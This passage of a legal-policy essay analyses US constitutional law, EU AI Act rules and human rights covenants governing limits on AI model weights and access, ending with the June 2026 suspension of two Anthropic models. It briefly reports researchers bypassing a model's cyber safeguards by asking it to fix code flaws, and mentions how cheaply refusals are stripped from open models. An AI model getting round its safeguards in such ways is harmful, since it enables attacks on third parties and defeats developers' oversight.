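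The comparison with a disc is imperfect because a player recovers the song that the musician recorded, whereas a model produces text that nobody chose. Paradis concedes that a model abstracts far more than a recording does, but sees nothing in existing law that makes the difference matter. His argument about choosing texts is strongest against a law that dictates a model's political views, as China's rules do. It is weaker against a law about whether a model can take over a web browser, since the officials behind it do not care which texts the developer selected. Rozenshtein's argument could also weaken with time, because it depends partly on weights being unreadable, and researchers have begun to work out what parts of a model do.

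In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (October 2026), Ben Vagle still calls the question unclear and proposes that any system for licensing weights include First Amendment protections regardless of the answer. This is good advice for a legislature, since the protections would slow licensing somewhat, but leaving them out risks a court striking down the whole law.

### Answers, tools and readers

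Whether the government may limit what a model answers is a separate question. The law professor Peter Salib argues that AI outputs are not protected speech, because no protected speaker is communicating through them. He argues that they still have some protection, because the First Amendment also applies, though less strictly, when a government regulates listening or the tools people speak with, such as loudspeakers.

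Salib, Rozenshtein and Doni Bloomfield develop the point in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. They note that ChatGPT can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm although OpenAI's engineers almost certainly know nothing about the subject, so the description is hardly the company's message. They still think a court should strike down a law that forbids AI systems to criticise the government.

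Others would protect the answers fully. Corbin Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that AI output is speech, not conduct, and that treating it as conduct would let the government decide what a model may tell people. The free-speech group FIRE distinguishes between systems that inform and systems that act, but its *What can burning a draft card teach us about agentic AI?* admits that one system can do both. For example, a model may explain a software flaw to its user and then use the flaw to enter a network. A law against the second step restricts speech no more than a law against burglary does.

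Whichever side is right about the model, its users have rights of their own. In Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the post office to hold back "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Court did so because the law burdened the readers. By the same reasoning, an American who wants to ask a Chinese model about history may have a claim even though Moonshot AI, which published the weights from abroad, probably has none.

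Rozenshtein accepts that users may have such a right, since a government could not ban a video game merely because its object code is unprotected. But he adds that most people use models in the cloud and so don't need the weights. That was a fair description in 2024 and probably still is, but it does not fit Hugging Face's investigators, who in July 2026 needed a model they could run themselves because the hosted ones had refused. A ban on publishing weights would prevent users in their position from using the model.

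### How closely would a court look?

Depending on how a court classifies a limit on AI, the government has much or little to prove.

| The court sees the limit as | What the government must show |
|---|---|
| A rule about something that is not speech | A rational reason |
| A rule about what something does, with a side effect on speech (intermediate scrutiny) | An important aim unrelated to suppressing ideas, and a burden not substantially greater than necessary |
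| A rule about the content of speech (strict scrutiny) | A compelling aim and the least restrictive means |
| A licence needed before publishing speech | Clear standards and prompt review by a judge, as well as a good enough reason |
| An order forbidding one particular publication in advance | A direct, immediate and irreparable threat |

The usual version of intermediate scrutiny is the O'Brien test, named after David O'Brien, who burned his draft card in 1966 to protest the Vietnam War. As FIRE explains, the Supreme Court upheld his conviction because the law punished him for destroying the card and not for his message. Under the test, such a law must be within the government's constitutional power and further an important interest. That interest must be unrelated to suppressing expression, and the incidental limit on expression must be no greater than is essential. The New York bandshell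 case made clear that "essential" does not require the government to choose the least restrictive means.

If weights count as speech, a court would probably apply only intermediate scrutiny to a limit based on training compute, because such a limit does not depend on what a model can tell people. But compute is a poor guide to danger. A limit on models that can explain how to make a pathogen fits the danger much better, yet it singles out speech on one subject, and courts usually apply strict scrutiny to such laws.

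A proposal by three Lawfare contributors would avoid the problem by treating every such limit as a rule about what model weights do. That is persuasive for cybersecurity, where the model itself can carry out the attack. In biology, the model mostly gives advice, which looks much more like speech. The constitutional argument for limits is therefore easier to make in cybersecurity, although the danger is greater in biology.

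Governments can regulate some advice, however. Paradis notes that appeals courts have let governments punish people for distributing instructions for tax evasion, drug manufacture and murder for hire. In Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), the Supreme Court went further and upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups training and expert advice, even for peaceful purposes. It did, however, review the ban more strictly than O'Brien requires. But someone who publishes weights is not advising a particular group, and a government that punishes people for instructions after a crime can see who used them and how.

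Laws that only require developers to publish information are easier to defend. In March 2026 a federal judge in California considered a state law that requires developers to post a summary of their training data, covering twelve topics such as its sources and whether it includes personal information. Elon Musk's company xAI argued that the law compelled it to speak. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reports that the judge treated the summaries as commercial speech that helps customers choose between models, and found the law probably valid. A rule requiring developers to publish a model's safety test results could rely on the same reasoning if it required only facts.

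### Two Supreme Court decisions from 2025

In TikTok v. Garland, decided in January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a law that would ban the video app in the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. About 170 million Americans used the app. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the law restricted speech, and found that it passed intermediate scrutiny. A court could rule on limits on model weights in the same way, without settling whether weights are speech.

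The government wanted to stop China from collecting data on TikTok's users, and the Court deferred substantially to Congress's predictions about that risk. TikTok proposed milder measures, such as disclosure and limits on sharing data, but the Court left the choice of measure to the government. The Court also did not object that other companies collect similar data, since a legislature may address one part of a problem at a time.

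These points would help a government defend a limit on open weights, but the comparison is limited. The Court stressed that its ruling was narrow. The TikTok law also let the app continue under another owner, while a ban on publication leaves an open model no such option. And a phone app sends data to its owner, whereas weights that run on a user's own machine need not send anything to the company that made them. A government would therefore have trouble showing that a ban on Chinese open models protects Americans' data.

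In Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton (June 2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes many adults prove their age on pornographic websites to keep out a smaller number of children. The majority saw the burden on adults as incidental, because a state may keep such material from minors and checking age is an ordinary way to do so.

A gate on dangerous AI abilities has a similar structure, with two differences. No document proves that someone means no harm the way a driving licence proves that they are an adult. A gate against hackers also reduces honest users' privacy more, because it is useful largely for recording who made each request, while the Texas law forbids websites and their contractors to keep the identifying information.

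### Licences and the film censor

A law that requires permission before publication is a prior restraint, which American courts treat with particular suspicion. The leading case on how such a system must work is Freedman v. Maryland (1965). Ronald Freedman had shown a film without first submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. Although the state admitted that the board would have approved the film, the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the system put too much of the burden on exhibitors. An exhibitor who disagreed with the board had to sue, could not show the film during the case, and had no guarantee of a quick decision.

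The Court required the censor to approve a film or go to court within a short, fixed time, and to prove that the film was unprotected. Any restraint before the judge ruled had to be as brief as possible, and the judge had to rule promptly. In Bernstein, the appeals panel similarly faulted the encryption licence because officials had almost unlimited discretion and the rules lacked adequate safeguards.

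Some permits need less than this. Thomas v. Chicago Park District (2002) concerned a rule requiring a permit for events of more than 50 people in the city's parks. Because the permit did not depend on what anyone planned to say, the Court did not require the city to go to court itself. The city needed only reasonably specific standards and a way for applicants to challenge a refusal.

A licence for weights could fall under either case. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights. Even if it does, they think a licensing system would be lawful if it had clear standards, prompt decisions and review by a judge, with the burden on the government. They expect much more difficulty with a system that classified AI research as secret, because the government can justify that kind of prior restraint only by a direct, immediate and irreparable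 threat.

Freedman's safeguards fit AI imperfectly because published weights cannot be recalled. A film shown for a week by mistake does little damage, and the censor can still stop it. A federal appeals court dealt with irreversible publication in 2016, in a case about files for 3D-printed guns. Defense Distributed, a Texas group, had posted designs online, and people downloaded them about 100,000 times before the State Department demanded their removal under its export rules. The group asked for an order allowing it to publish while its lawsuit continued.

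The court refused, by two votes to one, to let the group publish during the lawsuit, because the files would stay online essentially forever even if the group later lost. It did not decide whether the files were speech. The dissenting judge would have treated them as protected speech and, Rozenshtein notes, relied on Corley. The majority's reasoning strongly favours a government that wants to hold back weights during a lawsuit, but it also means that a government could win by delay. By the end of a year-long case, closed models would probably have lost their lead on cyber tasks, and the reason for the restriction would be gone. A deadline for the judge therefore matters even more for weights than it did for films.

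### How much deference does national security get?

Officials will often say that a limit on AI protects national security, and judges usually defer to them on that subject. In 2026, two courts reached different results in disputes between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. The department wanted Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

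On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that these measures unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. She also held that the government should have given the company notice and a chance to respond first.

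Lin accepted that the government was owed deference on national security, then checked its explanation against its conduct. The only written justification was a four-page memorandum, which came after two of the three measures. It relied on the claim that Anthropic could access its models once the military had them, but the government later dropped this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings nobody can inspect. Three days before the ban, Hegseth had threatened to use a law that would have treated the company as essential to national security. Soon after the ban, a senior official told Anthropic that a deal was "very close".

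The ruling protects a company that officials punish for criticising them, but it would not help a developer whose model failed a neutral safety test. *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026), by EFF, the digital rights group that once represented Bernstein, notes that the ruling left open whether a company's choices about how people may use its technology are themselves protected speech. A judge reviewing an order against open weights could still make the same checks, asking whether the evidence existed before the order and whether the government treated similar models the same way.

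A month later the federal appeals court in Washington upheld, by two votes to one, a separate designation of Anthropic under a different law. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority attributed the department's decision to the contract dispute, not the company's advocacy. The majority also accepted Hegseth's finding that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and his preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of each system that used Claude. National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW* (2026) reports that Lin had found no reasoned decision on that point in her case.

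The Washington case may not be over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear it, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Samuel Morse expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

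The disagreement has limited relevance to open weights because the Washington court was reviewing what the military buys and lets its contractors use in military work, where officials have the most freedom. When the court declined to suspend the designation in April, it described the harm as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A ban on publishing weights applies to everyone and burdens users who have no contract with the government. Judges are likely to defer most to a law that Congress passed after studying the evidence, as it did with TikTok. They have more reason to question an order that the executive issues alone, such as the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models, which relied on export control powers.

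### Three possible laws

If Congress banned the publication of all open weights and a court agreed with Rozenshtein that weights are not speech, the ban would need only a rational basis, and preventing misuse would be enough. Users who can't rely on a hosted model could still challenge the ban, and the court would then apply intermediate scrutiny.

The ban would probably fail intermediate scrutiny. In McCullen v. Coakley (2014), the Supreme Court applied that standard to a Massachusetts law that kept people off the pavement within 35 feet of abortion clinics to prevent obstruction. It struck the law down because the state had not seriously tried narrower measures and could not justify the zones just by showing they were easier to enforce. If 200 (an invented figure) of the more than two million models on Hugging Face were dangerous, 99.99% of the banned models would be harmless. Mandatory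 testing is an obvious narrower measure. The ban would also do little to stop attackers, who could still download the Chinese models already in circulation. The TikTok decision lets a government address only part of a problem, but its measure must still make a real difference to that part.

A licence that officials may refuse only after a model fails a test has a much better chance of being upheld. The Lawfare article examined a similar scheme, California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Under that bill, a developer had to certify that a very large model could not reasonably be expected to help cause mass casualties, or else take precautions that would probably have ruled out open release. The article's contributors thought the bill would pass intermediate scrutiny because it blocked open release only when the developer could not certify that the model was safe. They compared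 it with a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies.

They also described versions that would fail, such as one in which officials reject certifications without reading them or set a standard that no model can meet. Officials could set such a standard without bad intent if Krueger is right that existing tests cannot show a model to be safe. To avoid this, the law would have to require approval unless a test showed a named danger, such as helping a novice complete the steps of making a virus.

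If a court treated the test as a judgment on content, Freedman's safeguards would apply as well. A workable version might give the agency 30 days to test the model and either approve it or ask a judge to block it. The judge would have another 30 days and could hear dangerous details in private. Two months is a substantial part of closed models' lead over open ones, but it is much shorter than an ordinary lawsuit. If the agency missed its deadline, automatic approval would protect the developer from delay, but a single clerical error could then lead to an irreversible release. The law could instead require the agency to ask the judge for each extra week and explain why it needs the time.

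Of the bills now before Congress, the MONITOR Act comes closest to this design, and whether courts would uphold it would depend on the details of its standards and deadlines. The FRONTIER Act would give a regulator the kind of open-ended discretion that troubled the judges in Bernstein.

A law could also require AI companies to check the identity of everyone who uses an API. The Paxton decision helps the government here, since an identity check leaves the model available. But the Texas law covered only certain websites, while this one would apply even when people ask about their health, their religion or their government. If 200 million people each spent half an hour on the check, they would lose a total of 100 million hours. The Supreme Court has also protected anonymous speech, as in McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission (1995), which concerned unsigned leaflets about a school tax. Like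 the reply card in Lamont, a register of what people ask would deter some of them from asking.

An identity check limited to the few abilities that make misuse dangerous, such as writing working attacks, would be much easier to defend. Nobody would need to identify themselves to discuss politics, and security professionals often have to prove who they are anyway. The law could also require companies to delete identity records after a fixed period, which would bring it closer to the Texas law.

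Congress might prefer to check only foreign customers, who generally cannot claim First Amendment rights while abroad. This would do little for American users if they had to prove they were not foreign. A company could instead rely on billing addresses and ask for documents only when something looked suspicious. This would burden fewer people, but a careful attacker could evade it more easily.

### A stricter test in Montana

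States can protect their residents more than the Constitution does. In 2025 Montana enacted a "right to compute" law, which requires government restrictions on privately owning or using computational resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. The law counts software and machine learning as computational resources, as well as hardware, and defines a compelling interest as one that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model bills for state legislators, has promoted a similar text, and lawmakers in other states have introduced their own bills.

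The Montana law effectively applies strict scrutiny to limits on computing, so challengers don't have to show that weights are speech. This would change some results. A state that required identity checks for the flaw-finding model would have to explain why logging requests was not enough. A state ban on all open weights would almost certainly fail. A rule that denied a licence only after a model failed a test might survive for biology, where milder measures such as DNA screening still have gaps. The state would still need evidence that the test caught dangerous models.

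The law lists some interests that count as compelling, including action against fraud and harmful deepfakes. It also requires deployers of AI systems that control critical infrastructure to have a risk management policy. It doesn't mention biological weapons by name, so Montana would have to show that preventing them is an interest "of the highest order", which should not be difficult.

The law does not bind the federal government, so Montanans would still have to follow a national licensing system. It also does not apply to private companies, which can keep gating their own models. Montana's legislators can repeal it or make an exception by passing another ordinary law. Its main effect may be to make state and local officials look for a narrower rule when they would otherwise copy a broad one from elsewhere.

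## What would European Union and human rights law allow?

An American court would first have to decide whether model weights are speech, but a European court could leave that question open because European Union law also applies proportionality to limits on business and research. A developer who is barred from publishing a model loses some commercial freedom whether or not the weights are speech.

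### Where the rule comes from

Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union bars EU action that goes further than the treaties' objectives require. This limit applies to every EU law, including laws that affect no fundamental right. Under a protocol to the treaties, lawmakers must also keep the burden on businesses and citizens as small as possible and in proportion to the law's aim.

Under Article 52(1) of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, any limit on a right must have a basis in law, serve a general interest or protect other people's rights, and be necessary and proportionate. The four steps apply to that last requirement. The limit must also respect the "essence" of the right, so no gain can justify a measure that leaves nothing of the right. Judges rarely find that a law goes that far.

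Limits on AI models mainly affect three Charter rights. Article 11 protects the freedom to receive and impart information, Article 13 the freedom of scientific research, and Article 16 the freedom to conduct a business. The EU's Court of Justice has not decided whether model weights count as expression, but older case law gives some support for the view that they do. In Autronic v. Switzerland (1990), the Swiss authorities had refused an electronics company permission to receive Soviet television by satellite dish for a demonstration. The European Court of Human Rights held that free expression covers the means of receiving information as well as its content. The Charter must protect expression at least as well as that court does.

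A claim based on the freedom to conduct a business is the easiest to establish but also the weakest. In Sky Österreich (2013), a broadcaster had bought exclusive football rights, and EU law required it to let rivals show short extracts and to charge them no more than the cost of providing access. The Court of Justice upheld the rule and said that governments may intervene in business in many ways in the public interest.

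### Latitude and precaution

How strictly courts review a restriction depends on the right and the subject. In Fedesa (1990), manufacturers challenged an EU ban on certain hormones in livestock farming, arguing that there was no scientific proof the hormones were harmful. The Court of Justice upheld the ban because it overturns such policy choices only when they are "manifestly inappropriate" to their aim.

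The EU Court of Justice was much stricter in Digital Rights Ireland (2014), where it struck down a law that made phone and internet companies keep records of communications for at least six months. It did so partly because the law covered nearly the whole population, including people with no connection to crime.

If the court saw a limit on publishing weights mainly as product regulation, it would probably apply something closer to the lenient review in Fedesa. A law requiring AI companies to log every user's requests would get the stricter review. European judges might therefore accept a ban on a dangerous product more readily than a universal register, although Mill thought a register was the milder measure. A log limited to requests for working attacks would be easier to defend.

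The precautionary principle lets EU institutions act before the science is settled. In 1996 the European Commission banned exports of British beef after scientists reported a probable link between mad cow disease and a fatal human illness. The Court of Justice upheld the ban, ruling that the Commission did not have to wait until the danger was fully apparent.

In Pfizer Animal Health v. Council (2002), the court said that a ban can't rest on mere conjecture, but that inconclusive data can justify one if they adequately support the fear behind it. It upheld an EU ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, imposed for fear that bacteria would become resistant, although the EU's own scientific committee had seen no immediate risk. By that standard, the evidence that AI could help novices build pathogens is probably enough for a temporary limit, even though the one large laboratory trial found no benefit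 from the models of 2025. The evidence on computer crime is stronger, since testers have watched GLM-5.3 build working attacks.

Precautionary measures must still be proportionate. In a 2000 policy paper, the Commission wrote that they should also be consistent with similar measures, based on the costs and benefits of acting and not acting, and open to review as new data arrive.

Lawmakers must also assess the relevant effects of a law before adopting it. In 2006 the Court of Justice annulled a reform of cotton subsidies because the study behind it had left out some labour costs and the effect on factories that process the cotton. A ban on open weights would be similarly vulnerable if nobody had estimated its effects on hospitals and researchers. Users would struggle to raise this point because they can rarely challenge an EU law directly. They would usually have to sue in a national court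 and ask it to refer the question to the Court of Justice.

### How the AI Act treats open models

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has applied to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, since 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce those rules a year later. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but did not change the timetable for general-purpose models, as Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* explains. Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation* adds that models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

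The Act sorts these models into three groups.

| Model | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Open-source, no systemic risk | Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content |
| Other general-purpose model | The same, plus technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model |
| Any model with systemic risk, open or closed | All of this, plus adversarial testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |

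Open-source developers are exempt from only some documentation duties. To qualify, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, they must publish the model's weights, architecture and information on use, under a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute the model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a licence that bars commercial use or limits the number of users does not qualify, though licences may include reasonable, proportionate and non-discriminatory safety restrictions. Meta's Llama licence, which requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, would not qualify, and neither would a release that the developer charges for.

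An open model loses the documentation exemption when it poses "systemic risk", meaning its abilities could affect the whole EU market. Under Article 51, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have such abilities. The largest Chinese training runs exceed this threshold, so the most heavily trained open models face the full duties, but nearly all others on Hugging Face do not.

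*Article 52* gives developers two weeks to notify the Commission after a model crosses the threshold or they learn that it will. With the notification, they may argue that the model should be an exception. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the argument must rest on what the model can do. A developer might show that a large but badly trained model scores far below smaller ones. If the Commission is not convinced, the classification stands.

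This puts the burden of proof on the developer, much as Canada's old drug law put it on people caught with narcotics. But Oakes faced a conviction for trafficking, while a developer who fails to rebut the presumption has to test its model and manage the risks. The developer also knows far more about the model than the Commission does. A presumption that led straight to a ban would be much harder to justify.

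The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, so it can cover capable models that took less computing to train. The provider can ask for a reassessment six months after designation, which is about how long open models trail closed ones on cyber tasks. The provider must give new reasons, and a rival's release of an equally capable open model would be an obvious one.

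These rules do not forbid developers from publishing the weights of a systemic-risk model. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the EU's voluntary code of practice acknowledges that developers can hardly monitor open models after release, and encourages them to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to users. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral.

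The Act has a gap once a model is published. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals uses a tiny fraction of that. A person who strips the safeguards from an open model and republishes it therefore has none of the duties in the table, and the original developer can do little about it.

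### Restricting and recalling models

Article 93 allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission may also request measures to reduce a risk, but only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. The article does not repeat that condition for a recall, although a recall is more severe. The Charter probably fills this gap, because a court would ask why the Commission had not tried a milder measure. The Commission must normally also hear the provider first.

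Although the measure is called a "request", a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit is the higher one for any company with a turnover below €500 million. For a small open-source company with a turnover of €50 million, the maximum would be 30% of a year's revenue, though any actual fine must be proportionate.

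A recall works much better on closed models than on open-weight ones. If the Commission had asked Z.AI to withdraw GLM-5.3 a month after release, the request would have burdened law-abiding European companies and hardly any attackers, so it might have failed even the suitability step. With open weights, the Commission has to act before publication. The notice rule helps, since a developer usually knows in advance how much computing power it will use. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release.

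It is unclear whether the Commission has enough people to do so. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives the size of its evaluation unit in July. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments. So far it has mostly requested information. It sent its first formal requests on 29 August. Some concerned safety and security, and others, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned copyright and training data (Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). The Arabic news site Arab48 reports that Chinese companies also received requests, and that a request does not mean a company has broken the law.

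### A new ban that covers open image models

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) acknowledges that the ban interferes with freedom of expression and of business, but argues that it is proportionate. For adults, the ban covers only realistic images of identifiable people, and developers remain free to build general image tools. Developers of tools with other purposes must take "reasonable and adequate" measures against this misuse.

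The lawmakers also adjusted the rule for open models so that, after a user bypasses the safeguards, the developer must correct the problem only as far as is reasonable given how it released the system. The ban covers a general tool only if it can produce such images "without requiring significant technical modification". If a court decides that stripping an image model's safeguards, which may take only minutes, is not a significant modification, many open image models could be unlawful in the EU. Otherwise, the ban will do little about the modified open models that people most often use to make abuse images.

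### Is the graduated design proportionate?

Some critics want more safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* warns of a two-tier system in which closed models face rigorous scrutiny while equally capable open ones get very little. The Act's wording avoids this, since systemic-risk models lose the exemption, but enforcement may still produce it. A regulator can reach the European offices, customers and revenue of a company that sells a closed model there, while a foreign laboratory that only uploads a model file may have none of these.

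On the other side, Meta refused in 2025 to sign the code of practice, saying it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta has a commercial interest in lighter rules, but the uncertainty would be harder on a small developer without its lawyers. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains of overregulation and calls the Omnibus changes more cosmetic than real. She is writing about the rules for high-risk systems, so her criticism applies to open models only as a warning about paperwork.

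The basic design seems proportionate. It uses a crude metric to decide which models need testing and reserves the heaviest measures for the few that cause serious concern. Most users of open weights lose nothing. The design is weaker on suitability, because it depends on the Commission finding a danger before publication, with a small staff and sometimes without the developer's cooperation. Adding evaluators would improve it more than making duties stricter.

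### The two human rights covenants

Two United Nations treaties from 1966 cover much more of the world than EU law does. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart "information and ideas of all kinds", across borders and through any medium. This wording is broad enough that model weights could well qualify, though no UN body has ruled on them. Article 19(3) allows restrictions on three conditions, which lawyers call legality, legitimate aim, and necessity and proportionality. The UN Human Rights Committee explained these conditions in its General Comment No. 34 (2011), which is authoritative but not binding.

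**Legality** requires a published rule that is clear enough for people to follow and does not leave officials free to decide as they like. China's draft export rules, which cover models in the world's "top ten" without specifying whose ranking applies, would have difficulty meeting this requirement.

A restriction must serve one of a fixed list of legitimate aims: the rights and reputations of others, national security, public order, public health and morals. Preventing attacks on hospitals easily qualifies, but protecting a country's AI companies from foreign competition does not. A ban on Chinese models in retaliation for distillation would therefore need another aim, such as protecting intellectual property.

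To meet the tests of necessity and proportionality, the committee expects a government to choose the least intrusive measure that would work, identify the precise threat, and show a "direct and immediate connection" between the threat and the expression. These requirements are stricter than the intermediate scrutiny that American courts apply. The committee has also said that generic bans on certain websites and systems violate them. By analogy, a ban on all open weights would almost certainly violate them too, but an order against one model that had just failed a test might be allowed.

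Even that order could be hard to defend if a court read "direct and immediate" literally, since someone would have to make many decisions between downloading a model and releasing a virus. But the covenant also protects the right to life, and in 2018 the committee said that governments must take all necessary measures to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction, including to private groups. A government that knew a model could help novices build a pathogen, and did nothing, might breach the covenant too.

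Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights gives everyone the right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and obliges governments to respect the freedom that research needs. These protections fit many legitimate users better than the right to free speech does. For example, the immunologist who could not get a manuscript proofread and the Nigerian scientist designing a Lassa vaccine mainly wanted a research tool.

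Under the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, governments must realise the right to benefit from scientific progress progressively, as far as their resources allow, so nobody can demand immediate access to a particular model. Removing access that people already have is harder to justify. The committee that oversees the covenant accepted the precautionary principle in its General Comment No. 25 (2020) but wrote that it should not prevent beneficial scientific progress. The covenant also encourages international cooperation in science, which counts against limits that leave poorer countries without a substitute. However, governments dispute how far their duties to people abroad extend.

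Few people can enforce either covenant against the countries that make the strongest models. The United States ratified the civil and political covenant in 1992 but declared that people could not rely on it directly in American courts, and it never ratified the economic and social one. China ratified the economic and social covenant in 2001 but has only signed the civil and political one. Every EU member state has ratified both.

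### What companies owe

The covenants bind governments, so they do not cover most gates on AI models. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, fill part of that gap, though they are not law. Under these principles, every company should avoid infringing human rights, look for harm it may cause or contribute to, act on what it finds, and provide a remedy when it has done harm.

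AI developers can affect human rights both by releasing models and by restricting them. Publishing dangerous weights without testing them may contribute to an attack, while gating a model may reduce people's ability to do research or protect themselves. Nobody has a human right to one company's product, so an ordinary refusal is probably not an infringement when a good substitute exists. The case for an infringement is stronger when the few companies with the best models all refuse the same person.

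Under the Principles, companies that cannot deal with every harm at once should start with the most severe and those that could not be repaired. This supports strict limits on dangerous biology. But a company cannot offset harm to some people by doing good elsewhere. Anthropic is still responsible for considering the independent testers it excludes, even though its partners found thousands of flaws.

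Companies should also consult the people their decisions affect, which for a cyber gate means freelance testers and small security firms as well as banks. Complaints procedures should be accessible, predictable and transparent, and OpenAI's falls well short of that standard.

Meta has shown that a company can apply the covenant's test to its own decisions. It set up an Oversight Board to review decisions about posts on its platforms, and the board asks whether each removal met the conditions of Article 19(3). Meta has agreed to carry out the board's rulings on individual posts. An AI company could set up a similar board to review its refusals of access. That board would need to work much faster, because a security team with an intruder in its network cannot wait months for a ruling.

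A refused applicant who cannot resolve the matter with the company has one other option, a complaint under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, which include the same human rights duties. Governments that follow the guidelines, including the United States, run offices that accept these complaints. The offices can offer mediation and publish their findings, but they cannot order a company to grant access.

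## Was the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models proportionate?

The June 2026 order that took Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline lasted less than three weeks, but it is the best real case for applying the steps of the proportionality test. It restricted hosted models, not published weights. The government gave its reasons mostly in short letters that reporters later obtained, and much of the remaining record comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in defending its models.

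### About 18 days offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable went on general sale with strict filters, while only a small number of Project Glasswing partners got Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the US government, AISI and several private organisations had helped the company attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours, and none of them had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of cyber abilities at once. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the government had approved the release, but its only source for this is a person close to the company.

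Researchers at Amazon then bypassed some of the safeguards. According to Anthropic, they did this essentially by asking Fable 5 to read a body of code and fix its flaws. The model identified several flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials.

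A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. He required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, whether abroad or in the United States, and made no exception for Anthropic's own staff. The company had less than ninety minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. Reuters reports that Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its other models available.

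Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily after that. On 26 June Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity to the government and work with it on the release of future models, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*.

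### Export law without an export

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note, sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The department's export regulations also let it tell a company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will obtain a product.

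The department has regularly sent such "is-informed" letters to companies that sell chips or chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). No previously known letter had covered every foreigner in the world.

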